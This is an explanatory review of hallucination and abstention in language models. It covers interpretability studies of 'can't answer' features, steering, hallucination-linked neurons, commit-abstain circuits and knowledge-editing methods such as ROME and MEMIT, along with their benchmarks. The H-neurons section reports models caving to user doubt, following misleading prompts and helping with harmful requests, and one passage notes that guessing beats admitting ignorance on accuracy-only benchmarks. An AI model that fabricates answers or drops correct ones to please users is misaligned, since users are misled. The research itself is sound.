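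Search reduces the number of questions on which a model has to guess or abstain, but it doesn't necessarily make the model more willing to abstain. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses wrongly on the other 60. If search supplies 50 of the missing answers, the model's errors fall from 60 to 10. But the model still never abstains, so its hallucination rate as a share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly stays at 100%.

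A model also needs some knowledge to search well. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about "MCP", where the context makes clear that the user means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that doesn't recognize the term may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead, and the results won't help. A model that is confident in a false answer may not search at all.

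Even with the right documents, a model can misreport what they contain. This is why the legal benchmark run by Artificial Analysis compares each piece of work with the source documents for its task. These errors are easier to catch than false statements from memory, because a person or a second program can check them against the text.

Some questions can't be answered by searching, either because the fact, such as a person's birthday, isn't listed anywhere or because the question is too ambiguous without more information. OpenAI therefore expects accuracy to stay below 100% however well models search. On a benchmark that counts only right answers, a model that can't find a birthday still has a better expected score if it guesses a date than if it admits that it doesn't know.

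## Can the internal choice between answering and abstaining be adjusted?

When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one. Their 2025 study of the model's internal circuits, in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, suggests that the model recognized Karpathy's name and that this weakened an internal signal that would otherwise have led it to abstain.

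Training changes how often a model abstains by adjusting many parameters. If researchers can find the few signals that control whether the model answers or abstains, they may be able to adjust those instead.

### How a familiar name switches off abstention

Anthropic's researchers describe Claude's internal activity in terms of features, which are patterns of activity that each tend to occur with a particular concept, such as sports or unfamiliar names. They found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when Claude replies to a user. Unfamiliar names increase the activity of these features, and familiar names reduce it.

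The researchers asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name was unfamiliar to Claude, and it replied with an apology and wrote that it couldn't find a record of him. When they removed the chat format and had Claude continue a sentence about Batkin's sport, it wrote "pickleball". For Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball", and the "can't answer" features were weak or inactive.

To test this explanation, the researchers changed the features directly. When they strengthened the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Claude named an apparently random sport. When they weakened the same features on the Jordan question, it sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical". The Karpathy question also activated these features, though less strongly than the Jordan question did, and weakening them enough made Claude decline to answer.

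A model's training data may mention a moderately famous person thousands of times but state a particular fact about that person only once. The model can then recognize the name without having learned the fact, so this mechanism could explain some errors about rare facts.

But the explanation is incomplete. Strengthening the "unknown name" features didn't make Claude decline the Jordan question, and the researchers often had to push features far beyond their original levels to get an effect. Role-play can also affect the signal. In an August 2025 post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic reports that asking Claude to play a preschool student strengthened an "I don't know" feature, even though Claude knew the answer.

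### Finding a signal and changing it

A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for every token. Each layer takes this list as input and adds to it. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another's. A feed-forward layer, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), contains thousands of units called neurons. After the last layer, the model uses the list to compute how likely each possible next token is.

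Researchers usually look for a signal by comparing the model's internal activity on two sets of prompts. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they can subtract the average activity on one set from the average on the other to get a list of numbers called a "direction". They can also train a classifier to predict the model's behavior from its internal activity.

Both methods find only correlations. To test whether a signal affects behavior, researchers have to change it. They can switch off a component or, in a method that *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes, replace its output with an average. They can copy activity from one prompt into another, which is called activation patching. Or they can steer the model, either by scaling a component's output or by adding a direction to the residual stream:

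new activity = old activity + α × direction

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α reverses its direction. Steering takes effect while the model runs and does not change its weights.

### Steering with known and unknown names

A few months before Anthropic's study, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found similar signals in Google's Gemma 2 models. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the residual stream into a few directions from a large collection. One direction was active for the film *12 Angry Men* and another for the nonexistent *20 Angry Men*.

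Adding the unknown-entity direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction had a weaker effect overall, but it made the model invent an answer about a nonexistent player it otherwise said it didn't know.

The autoencoder was trained on the base model, so the signals probably existed before post-training trained the model to decline. The unknown-entity direction also made some attention heads attend less to the name in the question. These heads normally retrieve facts about the named entity, so steering may interfere with a model's recall as well as change whether it answers.

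Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the steering experiment on 400 questions about unknown entities. Steering raised abstention from 33% to 79%, but it pushed the signal beyond any value it took on ordinary questions. When they set the signal to a high value within its ordinary range, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could have been chance. They also copied the signal's value from questions about unknown entities into matched questions about known ones. This produced only about 12% of the natural difference in abstention between the two kinds of question, which was also not clearly more than zero.

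A strong intervention can therefore change a model's behavior through a mechanism that the model seldom uses. Che and Li also tested a direction calculated from the average difference between known and unknown entities in Llama 3.1 8B. Copying its value transferred 89% of the difference in abstention, but removing the signal eliminated only 7%, possibly because other parts of the model carry the same information. Finding a signal that can make a model abstain does not necessarily explain why it usually fails to abstain.

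### Abstaining from the wrong questions

Developers can also tell a model to abstain when it is unsure. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, found that this instruction mostly made them more cautious in general. On one benchmark, the models did much better on unanswerable questions, but their accuracy on answerable ones fell sharply. The study therefore tries steering features linked to abstention, aiming for a more selective effect.

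However, steering doesn't automatically make a model abstain only on unanswerable questions. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) reports results from steering with a direction that distinguishes unanswerable questions from answerable ones. At the strongest settings, the model abstained almost equally often on both.

| Steering | Abstains on unanswerable questions | Abstains on answerable questions |
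|---|---|---|
| Strongly toward abstention | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Strongly toward answering | 19.4% | 2.0% |

Steering a model's confidence has a similarly large effect. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Gemma 3 27B abstained 66.5% of the time when steered most strongly toward low confidence and 7.0% of the time when steered most strongly toward high confidence.

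A steered model can also state new falsehoods while it appears to abstain. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test question about who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. The answer is Cleopatra, but when steered toward abstention, Llama 3.1 replied that there was no record of such a person, and Gemma 3 said that neither man had children. A benchmark that counts rejecting a question's premise as abstention could record both hallucinations as successes.

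### Neurons linked to hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons that predict hallucination. They asked six models each trivia question ten times and, for each model, kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They then trained a classifier to tell false answers from true ones using each neuron's contribution to its layer's output. The training penalized the classifier for using many neurons, so it kept fewer than one in a thousand. Of these, they call the ones that predict a false answer "H-neurons".

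In Gemma 3 27B, the classifier correctly labeled 83.6% of new trivia answers, compared with 65.2% for a classifier that used random neurons. It usually also worked on biomedical questions and questions about nonexistent things. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier that used H-neurons did worse than the one that used random neurons on questions about nonexistent things (43.1% against 50.6%).

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and measured four other behaviors. Amplifying the neurons generally made models more likely to

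- accept a false premise, such as that cats have feathers
- follow misleading text in the prompt
- give up a correct answer when the user doubted it
- help with harmful requests.

Suppressing the neurons generally had the opposite effect. The researchers conclude that H-neurons reflect a general tendency to go along with the user, and that inventing an answer is one example of it. The effects weren't always steady. In Gemma 3 4B, a small model, agreement with a doubtful user first rose and then fell as the researchers amplified the neurons.

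Less compliance may not always be an improvement, although it sounds like one on all four tests. A model that gives less weight to misleading text might also give less weight to a correct document that contradicts its memory. Gao and colleagues say that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control, and that it is difficult to reduce hallucination while keeping the model helpful.

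In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the work on two small models. They could again predict hallucinations from a handful of neurons (H-neurons), but suppressing those neurons didn't improve the models' answers. In Gemma 3 4B, accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Suppressing random neurons in the same layers gave 48.2%, so more than half of the drop was not specific to H-neurons. The scoring counted "I don't know" as wrong, so some of the drop may have come from the model abstaining more often.

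The set of neurons wasn't unique either. In Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 neurons the classifier selected were strongly correlated with neurons it left out, and retraining it on resampled data often gave a different set. A classifier can detect hallucination from a few neurons that are good indicators, even if many others help produce it.

### The margin between answering and abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how adjusting the internal choice between answering and abstaining affects both kinds of error. They studied ten post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, using questions from three benchmarks.

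| Benchmark | Why some questions are unanswerable |
|---|---|
| KUQ | nobody knows the answer, as with unsolved problems and future events |
| SQuAD 2.0 | the supplied passage doesn't contain the answer |
| MuSiQue | one of the documents needed for the answer is missing |

Nguyen and colleagues measured each model's preference just before it wrote its first token. They listed 17 tokens that usually begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unclear", and treated all other tokens as the start of an answer. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. They defined

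margin = highest score of an answering token − highest score of an abstaining token.

A margin above zero means that the model's top answering token is more likely than its top abstaining token. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which made the answering token e^3.25, or about 26, times as likely. The sign of the margin matched whether the models went on to answer or abstain 97.6% of the time.

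The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with a mean AUROC of 0.811. But it was above zero for 27% of the unanswerable questions, and the share ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. The models had information about which questions were unanswerable but still answered many of them.

### Finding the components behind the margin

Every attention head and MLP layer adds to the residual stream, so the margin is approximately the sum of their contributions. Llama 3.2 3B answered yes, with a margin of +7.94, to a benchmark question about whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. A single MLP layer contributed +8.27. Without it, the sum would have been slightly below zero, which favors abstaining.

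To find the components that matter across many questions, Nguyen and colleagues gave each of the most promising ones a dial from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). They adjusted the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. From those settings, they pushed all the dials toward 1 and, in a separate run, toward 0. They classed a component as promoting commitment if its dial stayed on despite the push toward 0, and as promoting abstention if its dial stayed off despite the push toward 1. Components whose dials followed the push in both runs had little effect on the choice.

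The components that resisted made up 2.0% to 11.8% of each model (median 5.2%). About a quarter were MLP layers and the rest attention heads. Commitment components tended to come earlier in the network than abstention components. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a preference for answering builds up in the earlier layers, and that the later push toward abstention is often too weak to reverse it.

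The two labels are only approximate. The method compares a component's contributions on the two kinds of question, so one that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones counts as an abstention component, although it favors answering in both cases. As a group, abstention components usually do promote abstaining. Removing them made models switch from abstaining to answering on 17.1% of questions and from answering to abstaining on 7.8%. But in the 14-billion-parameter Ministral model, removing them had the opposite effect, with 2.9% of questions switching to answering and 17.5% to abstaining.

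### Amplifying abstention

Nguyen and colleagues then tripled the output of one group of components or the other. Half of their test questions were answerable, so the average of the two error rates is the share of questions on which a model made the wrong choice.

| Change | False commitment | False abstention | Wrong choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% | 30.8% |
| Abstention components × 3 | 19.7% | 41.5% | 30.6% |
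| Commitment components × 3 | 41.8% | 21.0% | 31.4% |

Amplifying the abstention components prevented about a third of the false commitments but added almost as many false abstentions, so the models made about as many wrong choices as before. This may still be worthwhile if inventing an answer does much more harm than withholding one, but a developer could make the same tradeoff by changing the threshold for answering.

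Amplifying the abstention components further, to 1,000 times their normal output, raised false commitment back to an average of about 26%. A model rescales its residual stream before each layer, so one enormous signal shrinks all the others. The abstention components evidently can't produce reliable abstention on their own. The commitment components had a stronger effect, and amplifying them tenfold cut false abstention to about 6%.

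### Reading the components instead

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the models' internal signals without changing them. It uses the contributions of the 16 to 64 components found in each model, along with a few summary figures, to estimate the probability that a question is answerable. The system abstains if that probability is too low.

The classifier made the right choice on 81.4% of questions, 12.2 points more than using the margin alone. False abstention fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The published figures imply that false commitment also fell, from 29.6% to about 24.5%. AUROC rose from 0.782 to 0.864 on the test questions, so the improvement did not come only from a change of threshold.

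An invented example with one commitment component and two abstention components shows how this is possible.

| Question | Commitment | Abstention A | Abstention B | Margin | Margin if A and B double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | +5 | −4 | 0 | +1 | −3 |
| Unanswerable | +5 | 0 | −4 | +1 | −3 |

The two questions have the same margin, so the model answers both. If we double both abstention components, it abstains on both. No threshold on the margin can separate the two questions, because the margin is a sum and doesn't show how much each component contributed. A classifier that takes the components as separate inputs can learn that B tends to respond to unanswerable questions and A doesn't, so it can answer the first question and abstain on the second.

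A simple classifier that gives each component its own weight gained 10.6 points, so most of the improvement probably comes from this kind of reweighting. The choice of components also matters. A classifier using the same number of other components was right 69.4% of the time, almost the same as the margin's 69.2%.

The average hides large differences between benchmarks. These rates, which can be calculated from the published results, are averages over the ten models.

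| Benchmark | False commitment, margin → classifier | False abstention, margin → classifier |
|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 35% → 8% | 24% → 7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 42% → 39% | 25% → 12% |
| MuSiQue | 12% → 26% | 47% → 19% |

On questions that nobody can answer, the classifier greatly reduced both kinds of error. On MuSiQue, the models had been abstaining too readily, so the classifier made them answer more, which more than doubled false commitment. A developer concerned mainly with invented answers would need a stricter threshold there.

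Nguyen and colleagues trained the classifier on examples from all three benchmarks. On two new benchmarks, without further training, it outperformed the margin by an average of 6.9 points. That average includes two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, for which they found the components and trained the classifier in the same way.

Some of the remaining errors may depend on how abstention is defined. In one test, a passage says that many of the Labour Party's key figures did not return to the Scottish Parliament, and the question asks whose key figures did return. The 3-billion-parameter Ministral model replied that Labour's did not. Nguyen and colleagues count this as a false commitment, but *AbstentionBench* would probably count it as an abstention because the reply points out the problem with the question.

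### Wrong answers to answerable questions

The study by Nguyen and colleagues covers only unanswerable questions. If a model confidently gives the wrong birthday for the retired dentist, the study would count that as a correct decision to answer, because the question has an answer. Kalai and Vempala's theorem is about this kind of error.

The fall in false abstention may also be less beneficial than it looks. Models probably declined some answerable questions that they would have got wrong. If the classifier makes a model answer those, the model's score improves in this study but users see more falsehoods. Researchers would have to check the extra answers for accuracy to find out how often this happens.

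Internal signals do contain some information about such errors. Ferrando and colleagues found a direction that separated a chat model's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73, toward the low end of the range that Yona and colleagues found in published studies. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) trains a classifier on a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is correct, and uses the resulting probability to determine whether the answer is trusted. Like the classifier of Nguyen and colleagues, this one reads the model's signals without amplifying them.

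### Confidence after steering

Steering a model toward abstention, like training it to abstain, worsens its generative calibration if the source of its training text would have answered. Steering can either improve or worsen its confidence calibration. Nguyen and colleagues report how well their classifier separates answerable from unanswerable questions, but not whether 70% of the questions it rates as 70% likely to be answerable actually are.

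*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) steered models away from a direction linked to overconfidence and measured calibration directly by comparing the models' stated confidence with their accuracy. Increasing the steering strength substantially improved calibration error and Brier score in all six combinations of model and question set, but in most of them the improvement peaked at a moderate strength and then leveled off or reversed. One likely reason is that very strong steering makes a model underconfident.

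Better calibration doesn't necessarily raise AUROC, so it may not help a user decide which answers to reject.

Che and Li cite a 2026 study in which Caio Vicentino repeated the entity-recognition work on a Qwen model. Steering a single feature didn't improve the model's calibration, and removing several features at once made it hallucinate more.

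## Does editing individual facts remove hallucinations?

Steering can make a model abstain more often, but it doesn't teach the model anything. If a model confidently gives a wrong answer, developers can instead try to replace the error it has stored with the correct answer, which researchers call knowledge editing. This usually changes a small part of the model's weights, so it takes much less computation than retraining the model.

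*Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that names Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist because its information is out of date. An edit specifies a subject (OpenAI), a relation (chief scientist) and a new object (Jakub Pachocki). If the edit works, the model names Pachocki from then on.

### Finding the layers that recall a fact

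The best-known editing methods find where a model recalls facts and then change the weights there. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses causal tracing for the first step, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record its internal activity.
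2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", so the model will probably get the city wrong.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but copy back the recorded activity at one layer and one token. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activity helps the model recall the fact.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activity at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring the contributions of MLP layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring those of attention layers recovered only 1.6. The researchers conclude that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject as the model reads the end of its name. They conjecture that any of these layers could store any fact, so their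 editing method changes only one layer.

### Writing in a new answer

The method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats one of the layer's weight matrices, W, as a store of keys and values. A key is a list of numbers that identifies a subject. Multiplying W by the key gives a value, another list of numbers that encodes what the layer stores about that subject.

To correct the error about OpenAI, ROME first computes the company's key, k\*. It runs the model on 50 short random passages that each end in "OpenAI", and averages the layer's activity at the end of the name. It then searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model complete "The chief scientist of OpenAI is" with "Jakub Pachocki". The search penalizes changes to the way the model completes "OpenAI is a", so that the company doesn't turn into something else. Finally, ROME changes the weights so that k\* retrieves v\*:

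new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the value the layer should give and the one it gives now. C, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarizes the keys of other stored facts. This change has the smallest total squared effect on the other values of any change that makes k\* retrieve exactly v\*.

Real keys contain thousands of numbers, but we can follow the calculation with keys of two numbers and values of one number. Let W be (2, 1). Nine other subjects have the key (1, 0), which retrieves 2, and a tenth has the key (0, 1), which retrieves 1. OpenAI's key is (1, 1), which retrieves 3, but the right answer requires 5. C then has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, and ROME adds 0.2 to the first weight and 1.8 to the second. OpenAI's value becomes 2.2 + 2.8 = 5. The values of the nine subjects rise only from 2 to 2.2, but the tenth subject's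 value rises from 1 to 2.8. The formula makes smaller changes to the weights for the parts of the keys that many facts share, so facts that depend on the other parts change more.

The key identifies OpenAI but not the question being asked about it, so the new value must also include everything else the layer contributes about the company, such as who runs it. An edit can damage those other facts.

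ROME, a method for editing individual facts in a language model, raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on edited facts from 22.2% to 99.8% on the standard zsRE question set, with one edit made at a time. "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT", the paper that introduced ROME, acknowledges that even a successfully edited model still guesses plausible new facts that are likely to be false.

### Editing many facts at once

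MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, can edit thousands of facts together. It puts the keys of the new facts side by side in a matrix, K₁, and adds this to the weights:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

R contains the differences between the values the layer should give and those it gives now. MEMIT balances errors on new facts against errors on old ones, whereas ROME requires the new value to be exact. In the small example, OpenAI's value would reach only 4.05, but the tenth subject's would rise only to 1.95. MEMIT also spreads the change across several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J.

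The researchers used GPT-J to test 10,000 edits that inserted true facts.

| Method | Right on edited facts | Right on rewordings | Right on unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| ROME, one fact after another | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

Repeated ROME edits left the model worse than no editing at all, while MEMIT corrected most of the errors with little measurable damage.

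Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, restrict the change further. From 100,000 facts in Wikipedia, they work out which directions the keys of existing facts hardly use. A matrix P then removes every other direction from the change, so multiplying the change by an existing key gives almost zero:

Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹.

Kₚ contains the keys of earlier edits, which protects those edits from later ones. The identity matrix I keeps the change small. Suppose our example had no tenth subject, so no other key used the second number. If we ignore I, AlphaEdit would add 2 to the second weight and nothing to the first. OpenAI's value would become 5 and no other value would change.

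After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B on CounterFact, a benchmark that replaces true facts with false ones, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original 98.9% of the time with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. But even with AlphaEdit, its score on facts about similar subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. AlphaEdit's mathematical guarantee covers the sampled keys, and evidently doesn't protect everything close to an edited fact.

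### Correcting errors that models really make

Most editing benchmarks don't check whether the model was wrong before the edit. Huang and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B already answered between 37% and 61% of the questions correctly on three popular benchmarks, so they built HalluEditBench from questions that models had got wrong. They turned facts from Wikidata, a public database, into questions with a single right answer and put them to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model gave more than 12,000 false answers. The benchmark uses about 2,000 from each, more than 6,000 in all, across nine domains, including geography, health and business.

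It gives each editing method five scores.

| Score | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | the question the model got wrong | Who is the chief scientist of OpenAI? |
| Generalization | the same fact in another form | rephrased, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions |
| Portability | questions that depend on the fact | Where was OpenAI's chief scientist born? |
| Locality | other facts about the same subject | Who is the CEO of OpenAI? |
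| Robustness | objections from the user, up to ten times | "Your answer to the original question is wrong." |

Huang and colleagues tested seven methods and found that the order of efficacy was roughly the same for all three models.

| Method, from best to worst efficacy | How it makes the correction | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | stores it outside the original weights | worse than no editing on other forms of the question; low robustness |
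| ICE | puts the right fact in the prompt | best generalization; locality about 60% on Llama 3; low robustness |
| LoRA | trains a small set of added weights | locality below 40% on Llama 3 and Mistral; low robustness |
| ROME | changes one MLP layer | locality below 40% on Llama 3 and Mistral, but robust on both |
| MEMIT | changes several MLP layers | same as ROME |
| FT-M | fine-tunes existing weights | efficacy about 60% on Llama 2 and Mistral; locality about 80% on Mistral |
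| FT-L | fine-tunes existing weights under a constraint | efficacy varied widely between models and domains |

FT-M scored almost 100% on all three older benchmarks but only 60% on the new one. The older benchmarks' inclusion of questions that the model could already answer doesn't fully explain this drop. On one of them, Llama 2 got more than 62% of questions wrong before editing and almost none afterward, so FT-M corrected nearly all of its errors. The new benchmark must also be harder in some other way, or score answers more strictly.

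The portability results suggest that models store an edit as an isolated answer. Most methods made the models worse at questions that depended on the corrected fact, and even ICE helped only slightly. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) reports gaps of up to 24% between performance on edited facts and on facts that follow from them. The old answer can also come back. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues) calls this "superficial editing" and finds it even with methods that score almost perfectly on standard tests.

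### Thousands of edits in a row

Developers find errors over time, so they may want to edit the same model repeatedly. Each edit changes weights that earlier edits already changed. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that repeated edits with ROME or MEMIT make a model slowly forget the facts edited earlier, and then suddenly ruin it.

AlphaEdit postpones the problem. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reproduced the method's main results and then continued to 10,000 edits. The table shows how often each model preferred the new answer to the old one on CounterFact.

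| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8% | 99% | 49% | 69% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11% | 97% | 48% | 48% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22% | 100% | 49% | 48% |
| GPT-J | 16% | 100% | 48% | 98% |

Choosing between the two answers at random would score 50%, so by 5,000 edits the corrections had in effect disappeared. Suresh and Hariharan can't tell whether GPT-J's later recovery is real or an artifact of the evaluation. Llama 3 8B also lost general ability, with its MMLU score falling from about 0.6 to about 0.1. On Phi-3 and Gemma 2, AlphaEdit failed even at 2,000 edits, perhaps because these models arrange or rescale their layers differently.

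Some newer methods keep working after more edits. *MEMOIR* (2025) reports tests on Llama 3 in which AlphaEdit scored 2% on edited facts after 15,000 edits, while the paper's new method scored 87%. The new method also scored 78% on reworded questions and 98% on leaving unrelated answers unchanged. GRACE scored 99% on the edited questions but only 28% on rewordings, so it had mostly memorized the exact questions. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that its method, StableEdit, remains robust over 2 million sequential edits.

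Developers who already have a list of corrections can avoid part of the problem by applying them together. According to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), batch editing still works at 10,000 edits, while leading sequential methods perform far worse. *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, by Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues, finds that an edit may also cause more damage if its subject is firmly embedded in the model or connected to many other things. By that reasoning, correcting a fact about OpenAI is riskier than correcting the retired dentist's birthday.

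### Are edited facts held too confidently?

In *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025) edited ten models with three methods, including ROME, and compared the probability each model gave its answers with how often the answers matched the edit. On reworded questions, accuracy rose more than confidence did, so models that had learned the edits were usually underconfident. We might expect overconfidence instead, because editing tries to make one answer likely. The researchers suggest that editing only has to make the new answer more likely than its rivals, and that there is then no incentive to raise its probability further.

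Post-training tends to make models overconfident, and in some edited models this partly offset underconfidence. In other cases, underconfidence could keep a correction from reaching the user. If a model has 60% confidence in the correct name of a chief scientist but abstains below 75%, the user gets an unnecessary abstention instead of a wrong name.

These experiments replaced true facts with false ones, such as changing Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian. Correcting a real error might produce higher confidence, because other things the model has learned may support the correction. *CaseEdit* (2025) reports that a model's confidence in one edited fact fell as more AlphaEdit edits accumulated, though the model still favored the new answer.

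*One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (Qiu, Hakso and colleagues, 2026) proposes SoftEdit, an editing method that takes several plausible answers, such as possible diagnoses, and a target probability for each, instead of forcing all the probability onto one answer. Each target is the probability that a person would give that answer, so the method is closer to generative calibration than to confidence calibration. If half of all doctors would name the same wrong disease, a perfectly edited model will name it half the time.

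Editing can also damage a model's confidence about unedited facts. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 174 unedited facts that it had known well, using passages that either agreed with the model's own answer or gave a different one. The different answer was sometimes a genuine update and sometimes false. Anand compared the two answers' probabilities to measure which one the model favored and how strongly.

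| After 1,000 edits | MMLU | Rise in average error along the risk–coverage curve |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 62.75% | 0 |
| Random weight changes of similar size | 62.5% | 0.5 points |
| Cautious LoRA | 62.75% | 10.7 points |
| MEMIT | 60.5% | 10.2 points |

After cautious LoRA, the model answered as many MMLU questions correctly as before, but it was much worse at telling when to believe a document. In the quarter of decisions where it was most confident, the error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%, so a system that answered only in those cases would have made over 50% more mistakes. The model also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so there was some general damage that its MMLU score didn't reflect.

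In a test with search, accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% with cautious LoRA and to 45.4% with MEMIT. Anand deliberately included misleading documents for every question, so ordinary searches would probably cause fewer errors. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because on Mistral 7B it varied more than threefold depending on the order of the same 1,000 edits.

### Does an edited model still abstain?

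None of these studies measures whether an edited model still abstains on nearby questions it can't answer. Anand's test always requires a choice between two answers, and locality scores record only whether an answer changed. A model that gives the same made-up CEO's name before and after an edit gets full credit, and one that switches from abstaining to making up a name loses no more points than one that replaces one wrong name with another.

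Editing in the dentist's birthday might cause new hallucinations. In the experiments by Anthropic and by Ferrando and colleagues, signals linked to a familiar name could stop a model from abstaining. If the edit makes the dentist's name seem familiar, the model might invent a birthplace where it used to answer "I don't know". ROME's penalty for changing how the model completes "the dentist is a" might limit this effect, but that is untested.

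*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) identifies a related gap. Some editors keep their corrections in a separate store and determine whether one applies to each question. Current benchmarks test only facts with a stored correction, so finding that none applies can only lower an editor's score. The paper proposes adding questions whose corrections are missing from the store.

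Researchers could extend that idea to test abstention. They would take a post-trained model that abstains reasonably well and collect questions it declines, such as the dentist's birthplace, the birthdays of other dentists in the town and facts about invented people with similar names. They would also collect questions it answers correctly. After making 1, 100 and 1,000 true corrections to other facts, they would ask all the questions again and let the model reply freely.

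The main result would be how many questions the model declined before editing but answered afterward, and how many of those answers were false. Researchers should also count new false abstentions and plot the risk–coverage curve before and after editing. To help explain any change, they could compare the edited model with one given random weight changes of the same size, as in Anand's study, and with the unedited model given the corrections in its prompt.

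### Ten thousand edits and a million missing facts

Unlike abstention, a successful edit doesn't have to reduce generative calibration. If the source always gives March 12 as the dentist's birthday, an edited model that does the same matches the source better than one that guesses. For that one fact, the edit has much the same effect as adding the town newsletter to the training data.

Removing hallucinations by editing individual facts is difficult because there are so many facts. Suppose a million facts are missing from the training data, all equally likely to come up, and together they account for a missing mass of 20%. If developers correct 10,000 of them perfectly, they remove 1% of the missing mass, which falls to 19.8%. They could do better by choosing the facts that people ask about most. If those 10,000 facts accounted for 10% of the missing mass, it would fall to 18%. But facts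 that come up very often are usually in the training data already.

Editing also requires someone to know the correct fact. ROME will insert a falsehood as readily as a fact, as CounterFact demonstrates. If checking a fact takes five minutes, checking 10,000 takes about 830 hours and checking a million takes about 40 years of full-time work. StableEdit may be able to make 2 million edits, but it can't supply the right answers. A developer with a million verified facts could put them in a database for the model to search, without changing the weights.

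Small side effects also matter at this scale. In the MEMIT experiment, the edits corrected about 7,000 of the 10,000 target facts. Accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 26.6%, which is within the margin of error. If the drop was real, the model lost about 1.5% of the unrelated facts it had recalled correctly. For a model that recalls a million such facts, that would be about 15,000 new errors, about twice as many as the edits corrected. Only a very large benchmark could rule out a drop this small.

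### Invented software packages

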